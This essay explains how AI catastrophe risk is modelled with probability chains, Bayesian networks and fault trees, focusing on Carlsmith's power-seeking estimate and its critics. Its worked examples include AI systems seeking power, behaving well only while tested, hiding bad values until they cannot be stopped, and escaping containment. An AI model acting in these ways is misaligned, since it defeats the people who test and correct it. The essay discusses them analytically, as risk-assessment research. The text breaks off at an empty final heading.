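# Why formal structured models of AI risk see little use compared with narrative arguments

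## Formal models, narrative arguments and calibration

Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some have built explicit models of the risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities to reach an overall estimate, and others have drawn networks of causes and attached numbers to them. Most people who argue about the risk reason in prose instead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed the field after a workshop with 22 experts and found that most work on catastrophic AI risk "remains primarily qualitative". They write that scenarios have grown more sophisticated, but that there are still few methods for assigning them probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose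 AI now calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model and estimate risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not specify what those methods are.

A formal structured model has explicit variables, dependencies and numerical values, so anyone can recompute the result from the inputs. A narrative argument is a case for or against a risk, made in prose or as a scenario, whose conclusion isn't calculated from stated inputs. An essay that ends with "about 10%" is still a narrative argument if no arithmetic leads to that number.

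Formal risk models also need narratives. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. In their view, estimates give an incomplete picture without scenarios, and decisions that trade one risk against another need estimates as well as scenarios. It seems best to treat narrative and formal reasoning as two ends of a scale.

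### One claim in four forms

One claim about AI risk is that a company will release a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and that serious harm will follow. As a story, it might go like this. The company is behind its main rival. Its new system has learned in training to pursue high scores on its tasks regardless of what its users want. The safety team asks for three months of testing and gets two weeks. Thousands of firms use the system to keep their accounts, and by the time an auditor notices that it has been falsifying records to hit its targets, the losses have reached billions.

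The same claim as a numbered argument:

1. The company's next system will be misaligned.
2. Testing before release will be too weak to reveal this.
3. A misaligned system that gets through weak testing will cause serious harm.
4. Therefore the company's next system will cause serious harm.

The argument leaves out the story's rival and auditor, and a critic can now point to the step that looks wrong. It is also far too strong, because hardly anyone who tells the story is certain of every premise.

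A chain of conditional probabilities fixes that by giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, that testing has a 30% chance of being weak if the system is misaligned, and that serious harm has a 50% chance if both are true. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

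That 3% covers a single route to harm. A misaligned system might do damage even after good testing, and an aligned one might fail in some ordinary way. A Bayesian network can represent all these routes. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that relates AI misalignment, insufficient testing, adversarial attacks and harmful outcomes. Two causes and one effect are enough to show the arithmetic.

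One arrow runs from "misaligned" to "serious harm" and another from "weak testing" to "serious harm". With no arrow between the two causes, testing is equally likely to be weak whether or not the system is misaligned. The chances of the causes stay at 20% and 30%. The fourth column below is the conditional probability table for serious harm.

| Misaligned? | Testing weak? | Chance of this combination | Chance of serious harm in this case | Product |
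|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0300 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.0140 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.0120 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.0056 |

The products add up to 0.0616, so the chance of serious harm is about 6.2%. The top row is the old chain, which gave 3%, and the other three rows roughly double that. We can also use the network to reason from outcome to cause. If serious harm has occurred, the chance that the system was misaligned is (0.0300 + 0.0140) ÷ 0.0616, or about 71%, up from the initial 20%.

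The same rule holds for a network of any size. The probability of a full set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ). But each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the table for its effect, so two causes need four entries and ten need 1,024.

The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a method for turning written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks with the help of language models. The method first extracts the claims and the links between them, then adds probabilities. A link in these networks represents causal influence, whereas in an ordinary argument map it means that one claim supports another. Somebody therefore has to decide what causes what for each link, and the original essay may not have settled that question.

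### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the structure

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables and links the model should contain. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of large energy models, gives the cost of a solar panel as an example of the first and the mathematical form of people's preferences as an example of the second. It adds that energy modellers have historically focused less on structural uncertainty.

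According to the glossary *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, modellers examine uncertainty about parameters by running the model over a range of values, and uncertainty about structure by comparing models built differently. The small network above shows why the distinction matters. Its least certain number is perhaps the 50% chance of harm when the system is misaligned and testing is weak. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raises the final answer from 3.8% to 8.6%.

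Now suppose that a misaligned system can often tell when its makers are testing it, and behaves well during those tests. Testing will then be weak more often when the system is misaligned, so the network needs an arrow from misalignment to weak testing. Suppose testing is weak 80% of the time for misaligned systems and 17.5% of the time for others. It is still weak 30% of the time overall, and the table for harm is unchanged. The probability of harm becomes 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.01 = 0.0976, or about 9.8%. Adding this one arrow moves the result outside the range produced by the sweep from 10% to 90%.

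An invented example can only show that this is possible, but *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies* reports that in models of disease, differences in structure can change projections more than differences in parameter values, and that the usual sensitivity tests miss this because they don't vary the structure. Models of AI risk seem vulnerable to the same problem. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Including the dependencies takes a lot of work, because ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each dependency may require further numbers that nobody knows well.

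Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes parameter uncertainty, model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analysis has left something out. The last two are structural in the sense used above. For AI, completeness uncertainty is probably the harder of the two, because no one has a full list of the ways a general-purpose system can fail.

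### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

A clear, well-organised model can still produce the wrong number. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and we can't judge it from a single forecast and its outcome.

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, and a model can have good discrimination but terrible calibration. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that assigns a 7% risk to one kind of patient and 1% to another, when the true rates are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but both estimates are far too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation study with 2 million British patients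 that compared two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.771 and 0.776. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better but overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

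How much calibration matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing which AI danger to work on first may need only a correct ranking, but a regulator who forbids the release of any system above a fixed level of risk needs accurate risk estimates.

Coherence, the third property, means obeying the rules of probability. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, and two things together cannot be more likely than either alone. People's unaided judgments can break these rules. A Bayesian network has the advantage of always following them, as long as its tables contain proper probabilities, but this doesn't protect it against bad inputs. Doubling every chance of harm in the example, to 100%, 20%, 10% and 2%, doubles the result to 12.3%, and the network is still coherent. Calibration depends on how well the probabilities match what happens. If harm follows in 6% of such cases,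 a coherent model that always gives 12% is badly calibrated.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, asked when coherent forecasters should expect to be calibrated. Those who learn the outcome of every earlier event before making the next forecast should always expect it. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated on it only if they also regard the events as independent. Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem to lack both feedback and independence. No outcomes are known yet, and if misalignment turns out to be much easier to prevent than people thought, many of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

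The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to misstate their beliefs. The form now common is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.065. Answering 50% both times would score 0.25.

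The original version summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and its values were twice as large. Brier used that scale to score ten actual forecasts, which received 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and discrimination, and a good score alone does not show which of them produced it.

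Brier scores do little to separate forecasts of rare events. If no AI catastrophe occurs, the scores of a person who gave it 1% and a person who gave it 5% will differ by only 0.0024 on that question, although the two would probably want very different policies. Checking calibration directly takes many cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the flood records available to flood modellers. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimates with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Such trials can expose a bad input, but they don't test the final probability of catastrophe.

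### What "hidden judgment" could mean

A common complaint is that formal models hide judgment calls behind arithmetic. This conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The choice of variables and links in a formal model determines its result. Modellers make that choice before they estimate any numbers, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which type of model suits which AI risk. Touzet and colleagues, who favour Bayesian networks, concede that the graph is a strong assumption and difficult to validate fully. A fair test of how much the choice matters would be to give several teams the same risk and evidence, then compare how much the answers differ between teams with how much each team's answer changes when it varies its own inputs.

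Many of the inputs to formal models of AI catastrophe are guesses, because experts' estimates stand in for missing data. Jackson and colleagues warn that leaning too heavily on experts "risks shifting the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment". But an essayist who ends with an overall probability is also guessing, in one large step. The useful question is whether several small guesses combined by a rule are better calibrated than one large guess, and researchers can study that using questions whose answers they already know.

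Readers may also trust the output more than the inputs warrant. Touzet and colleagues caution against giving numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise, and participants in the 2026 workshop worried that finely detailed models built on sparse data would create a false sense of accuracy. An experiment could test this by showing some readers a case with the model and others the same case without it, then measuring how confident each group becomes. Publishing the assumptions may not fully solve the problem. All six input numbers in the small network above are visible, and anyone who disputes one can change it and recompute. Readers could also see every arrow in the network, but they had to think of an arrow from misalignment to weak testing before they could notice that it was missing.

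## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its rebuilds

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain of conditional probabilities about AI. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system that makes plans in pursuit of the wrong goal has a reason to seek power. Such a system would work against the people trying to correct it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

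Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

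| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
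| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own. Anyone who now treats that step as certain gets 7.9% by multiplying the other five. He puts the third step at 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he was unsure how common that would be. He also gives the fifth step 40%. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control, but thinks a world that has already let its AI systems do that much harm is in serious trouble.

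Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound even for this one kind of risk. When he used low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

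In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new numbers for the steps. Doubling the fifth step to 80% would explain the increase, but so would smaller rises in several steps. Readers can't tell which he had in mind, so they can't recompute the new figure as they could the old one.

Some of the judgment behind the original figure is also hard to see. Carlsmith writes that the argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", that such visions of the future are usually wrong, and that the people he talks to most about AI risk are mostly worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" when he chose the probabilities. A critic can dispute the 40% on step three but can't tell how much he lowered it out of distrust for this type of argument.

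### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith posted the reviews whose writers agreed to publication. With later additions, the list has twelve names or pseudonyms. In 2023 he added reviews by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The median of the expert reviewers' estimates was 9.15%, but they varied widely. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six steps at all and left blanks, so the median covers only those willing to work within Carlsmith's structure.

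Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave one of the higher estimates. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, uses a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix: APS systems become feasible, building aligned ones is much harder than building ones that only look safe, and the deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these steps 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for about 77%.

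The shared steps show where this gap comes from, which readers would have to work out for themselves from two essays that ended in "about 5%" and "about 77%". Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first step contributes a factor of only 1.3, the second 2.7 and the third nearly 5. So although Soares expects the technology sooner, the two differ far more about what happens afterwards. In particular, Soares doubts that the world would get a warning disaster big enough to change its behaviour and small enough to survive.

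### The Analytica rebuild

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander rebuilt the six steps in Analytica, a program for drawing models as linked variables and computing results from them. The work was part of MTAIR, a project to map the arguments about AI risk. Anyone with a web browser could move six sliders, see the resulting probability and compare it with the reviewers' answers.

The rebuild models the disagreement among the reviewers. For each step, the modellers converted the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and fitted a bell curve to them. The program then draws a probability for each step from its curve, multiplies the six together and repeats the process. In one of the published graphs, half the results are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

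Half the results fall below 1%, which is odd given that the reviewers' own median was 9.15%. This probably happens because the program draws the six values independently. A reviewer who thinks alignment is very hard may well also think that people would fail to contain a misaligned system, but the program can combine one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. Many of the results therefore come from combinations that no reviewer proposed, although the modellers read the graph as the spread of expert opinion on the final risk.

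The rebuild also tries to combine the six steps with "outside views", which judge a claim by the record of similar claims. Users consider how past predictions of extinction, of transformative technologies and of the long-term future have turned out. They also consider whether this century is likely to be the most important in history, and whether AI resembles a new species that could displace us. They then enter credences between 0 and 1 and choose how much weight to give them against the six steps. Dashed arrows in the diagram connect some of these considerations to the inputs, but they are only reminders and don't affect the calculation, so users have to turn the historical record into a number themselves.

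That matters because the outside views can be given a large weight. The modellers later held a workshop where fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, recommended giving these views as much weight as the six steps, which was more than the model gave them by default.

The participants also found problems with the steps themselves. They thought the trillion dollars of damage in step four was a poor fit for a quiet takeover through manipulation or economic pressure, and they weren't sure whether spending on defence should count towards it. Step three caused a bigger problem. Even if alignment is hard, some developers may manage it, so aligned systems may already be helping with defence when a misaligned one appears. To answer steps four and five, a person has to imagine worlds with and without such help, and with and without earlier warnings, then average over all of them. Several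 participants wanted to split step three into one question about whether anyone builds a misaligned system and another about how hard it is to build an aligned one.

They had doubts about the first step too. Most forecasts of AI progress concern "artificial general intelligence", which forecasters often define by a set of tests. A system might pass those tests without being able to plan over long periods or understand its strategic position. Someone who uses such a forecast for the first step is using the probability of a different event, and the mistake won't be visible in the final estimate.

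### Means, medians and steps that move together

Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that most estimates of AI risk are too high because they ignore uncertainty about the steps. Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund whose central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. To estimate the same probability, Froolow adapted Carlsmith's steps and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%.

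Froolow then chose one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The headline figure was their geometric mean, 1.6%. A geometric mean multiplies values together and takes a root, so very low values pull it down a long way. (Froolow applied it to the odds and converted the result back to a probability.)

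The skew towards low numbers is real. If four steps each have a 60% chance and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% can't raise it. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1%, the skew disappeared, so it comes from the wide disagreement about the steps. But this doesn't mean the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%, as a chain of two steps shows.

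Suppose we think the right probability for each of two steps is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the steps are independent, there are four equally likely cases, with products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Our uncertainty leaves the mean at 0.25, the same as if we had used 0.5 for both steps, but lowers the median and the geometric mean to 0.09.

In 400 imagined worlds, with 100 in each case, catastrophe happens in 1 of the first hundred, 9 of the second, 9 of the third and 81 of the last. That is 100 worlds out of 400, a mean risk of 25%. An insurer that set premiums for a 9% risk would collect only about a third of what it had to pay out. Anyone weighing the chance of a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it needs the mean.

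The mean of the product depends on whether the steps move together. If both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If one is high exactly when the other is low, the product is always 0.09. In general, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X, Y), where E means the average and cov, the covariance, measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. In our example, the covariance is 0.16 when the steps move together, which accounts for the rise in the mean.

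The Analytica model behaves the same way. As its makers widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own numbers, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% but the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the drop in risk was an illusion. The essay puts the simple average for Froolow's survey at "perhaps around 15%", close to the Future Fund's starting figure.

The sampling method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. It works there because the paradox is about the chance of finding nobody, which an average can hide. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has ten billion civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding nobody. But if a coin toss decided whether the risk from AI was 50% or zero, the chance of catastrophe would be the average, 25%.

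Dependence is also a problem for the survey. Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but thinks a better statistician could fix it. Respondents who worry about one step probably tend to worry about others. If so, drawing each step's probability independently makes the mean too low as well as the median.

Froolow's other conclusion is more convincing. A risk that could be either 1% or 81% calls for different plans from one known to be 25%, and it may be worth spending a lot to find out which it is. In the survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain a system that tried to gain power. On average, the self-described experts put the chance of failure at 76%, while the whole group put it at 57%. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between their overall estimates. Research could only narrow that gap, though, if it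 produced evidence that changed respondents' minds.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

The opposite complaint is that chains of this kind make catastrophe look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

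Yudkowsky identifies three errors. First, when forecasters estimate a later stage, they don't properly assume that the earlier ones have happened, and even those who know they should don't change their minds enough. If Trump has won four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chances in the fifth should go up. Second, forecasters forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Third, people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the same idea, adds that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially easy to persuade. The market price implied chances of about 80% and 90% for the last two stages, figures such readers would have found reckless.

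One surprising nomination can't show that staged forecasts are usually too low. The comparison with the markets is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver did not account for success in the earlier stages when he assigned 50% to the later ones.

Soares makes the same criticism of Carlsmith. If people try to look reasonably uncertain at every step, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ over n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. When Soares tried the six steps, he got 69%, compared with 77% for three. He took the drop as a sign that he was prone to the same error.

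The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a little more evidence. When Froolow asked directly about the chance of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%, against 18.7% from multiplying the steps. The self-described experts gave 39.1% directly and 29.6% by steps. Multiplying the steps gave a lower figure in both groups, as Soares would predict, but the gap was far smaller than the factor of 17 between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because Froolow multiplied the average answers for each step, which gives too low a figure if the same people were pessimistic about several steps.

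Carlsmith anticipated much of this. His report warns that the number of premises can affect the final probability and that people may not update enough on the earlier steps. He wrote the three-step version as a check, and it gave almost the same figure as the six-step one. If he had been drifting towards 50% at every step, the three-step figure would have been about eight times the six-step one. But the check is weak, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his versions consistent.

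Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Treating such a claim as a single step would hide how much it requires. For AI, he thought any story of catastrophe required at least that the technology arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He accepted that something like a very fast jump in AI capabilities could make several steps go wrong together. He was also considering a higher figure for step five, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be well on the way to losing control.

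Others objected to the word "fallacy". Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had already revised the estimate after criticism, removing steps that were very likely to succeed and cutting most of the probability he had reserved for "other" failures. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates "all the time". *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) still argues that the method systematically gives answers that are too low, though its author is only about 75% confident in the essay's claims.

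The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate those probabilities accurately. A later section covers laboratory experiments on breaking a judgment into parts, which can test this.

### Survival as a chain

Carlsmith's appendix also restates his argument as a list of ways things could turn out well. This gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 100% minus the original 5%. Soares did not find this version helpful. Humanity is safe if any one of the steps to disaster fails, so assigning middling probabilities to the steps raises the estimated chance of survival. With six steps at 50% each, that chance would be 63 in 64.

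He proposed a different chain, in which humanity survives only if there are at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. As an illustration, he gave these conditions chances of 50%, 75% and 60%. None of these looks extreme, but multiplied together they give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

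Carlsmith replied that everything depends on whether humanity really needs all three. A chain towards survival leaves out other ways to be safe. If humanity still had a 30% chance of surviving with at least one of the three missing (an invented number), its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is twice the original 22.5%. Carlsmith's own chain towards catastrophe similarly leaves out other ways to fail. If these led to disaster in 5% of the cases where his six premises don't all hold, his 5.1% would become 9.9%.

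A survival chain can easily omit the possibility that humanity muddles through. The Analytica modellers point out that humanity survived earlier dangers, such as the Cold War, without first meeting a fixed list of conditions. They also describe a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to forget that people who hear a warning may act on it. Soares thinks AI is different because many groups are working on it and any one of them could cause the disaster. The modellers and the workshop participants didn't think either framing was right in general. The modellers suggested building both kinds of chain and comparing them in detail, but the 2023 model contained only Carlsmith's.

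### Putting time into the model

A chain of steps towards catastrophe can also leave out ways to be safe, and Froolow discussed one of them in a later essay. Carlsmith's chain treats alignment as either hard or not, which omits the possibility that it is hard but researchers solve it before a dangerous system does its worst damage. Froolow had searched the online forums where people discuss AI risk and found many ways of estimating the inputs but only one published model structure, Carlsmith's.

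Froolow rebuilt Carlsmith's chain of steps as a model in which the outcome depends on which of three events happens first: a catastrophe caused by AI that humans can't control, a complete solution to alignment, or another disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The AI catastrophe happens only after all of Carlsmith's steps, and every stage takes time. Froolow drew the times at random from the survey answers and ran the model thousands of times, but fixed the probability of each step at its average so that only the change in structure could affect the result.

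The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Most respondents expected any catastrophe to come before a solution to alignment, but about 20% expected the solution first, and a model that uses only the typical dates ignores that 20%. When Froolow moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk fell by about half, because researchers had more time to find a solution. In the race, much of the probability removed from AI catastrophe went to other disasters that happened first, so the AI figure alone makes the world look safer than it is.

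Froolow saw drawbacks in the new model. It assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the risk then drops to zero, and it ignores how governments might change research funding as the danger grew. Carlsmith's simpler chain makes no assumption about either. The change of structure also mattered much less than the choice of inputs. It cut the estimated risk by about a third, whereas Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates differed by a factor of 17 even though they used the same three steps. But Froolow, who claimed no expertise in AI, had changed only one structural assumption, and expected that an expert could find others with at least twice the effect.

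## Bayesian-network and cross-impact models of AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain follows one route to catastrophe. Fault trees, Bayesian networks and cross-impact matrices can represent many, and since 2016 several researchers have built them for AI. The two most ambitious projects, ASI-PATH and MTAIR, were never fully quantified. Pilditch's simulation was, but it took most of its numbers from other people's existing estimates.

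### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one called ASI-PATH. The failure at the top is a catastrophe caused by a system far more intelligent than people, which has grown out of a "seed AI" that kept improving its own hardware or software. Six things must all be true for this to happen:

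1. Self-improvement of this kind is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

Lower layers break these conditions down. Under the fourth, for example, the tree has three approaches to making goals safe, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during self-improvement, for a total of 30 points of failure. Barrett and Baum took the structure from published work, especially Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and added arrows from measures such as review boards for risky research to the failures they might prevent. They assigned no probabilities, because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research.

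They were also unsure about some of the logic. One part of the tree covers four safety measures that developers could build into the seed AI. Any one of them might be enough, or safety might require all four. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others (I invented the figures in this example, like those in the small network earlier).

If four safety measures each have an independent 30% chance of failing, the overall risk depends on how many of them safety requires. If one working measure is enough, the chance of failure is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four are needed, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Barrett and Baum marked such junctions "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. Even odds would give 38%, a figure that depends far more on the choice between the two versions than on modest changes to the 30%.

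A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added some numbers to the top of the tree. Their paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks a system with bad values might hide them until it was too strong to stop, but Goertzel expects it to reveal them while it is still weak. They also disagree about how hard it is to teach an AI system human values and whether a system with bad values might develop better ones.

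| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Modellers' weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the system safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The system does not give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | Weighted result: 0.25 |

The modellers inferred these probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, chose the weights themselves, and set the other three conditions to 1 "for convenience". They thought 25% was probably too high, because people might never build a seed AI, and warned that some inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

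The table makes the modellers' judgments easy to challenge. The two products differ by a factor of five, but the dispute about deception contributes a factor of only 1.2, because the modellers decided that it should change the chance of failed containment by ten percentage points. Someone who sees deception as the main danger would want a much larger change. The result also depends on how the modellers combine the two views. With equal weights the model gives 26%, which assumes that Bostrom could be right about one condition and Goertzel about the next. If one of them is right about all three, equal weights give the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

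Baum and colleagues also used the tree to examine confinement, such as cutting a system off from the internet. Confinement should make containment more likely to succeed, but a system with little human contact may have less chance to learn human values. The model shows where the two effects combine, but determining which is larger would require estimates of how each changes as confinement gets stricter, and the paper doesn't provide them.

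In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) suspect that fault trees on their own are too simple to give much insight into AI catastrophe. They worry that the danger comes from interactions between technical, economic and political forces as well as from failures of individual parts.

### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to include those wider forces. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year, and volunteers from elsewhere joined the team. In 2021 the team published a large map of the disagreements about AI risk, building on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It covers progress in hardware, possible paths to human-level AI, the speed of later progress, the value of different kinds of safety research and several ways to lose control of AI. An arrow in the map means learning about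 one thing should change our estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second.

The team planned to fill the map with experts' probabilities and calculate the chance of each kind of failure. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, explains that the team didn't start by asking for numbers because experts use some of the central terms differently, so two people who both answer "30%" may be answering different questions. People who don't already worry about a problem may also not understand the question, and leaving them out would bias the result.

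They turned instead to pile sorting, a technique from anthropology in which an expert sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups and explains the choices to an interviewer. The team had tried this on its own members but not yet on outside experts, and hadn't found a way to summarise the results without a long discussion. It also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the map itself was wrong. The team acknowledged in the post that the map might prove more valuable than any numbers put into it.

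The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes initial software that "can incorporate probability estimates", but the full map seems never to have received any. In its later Analytica rebuild, the project put numbers on Carlsmith's six steps instead. This was much narrower in scope, but understandably so, because a map that keeps every serious disagreement about structure needs numbers for each version of the structure, and the experts hadn't yet agreed on what the boxes meant.

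### Pilditch's simulation

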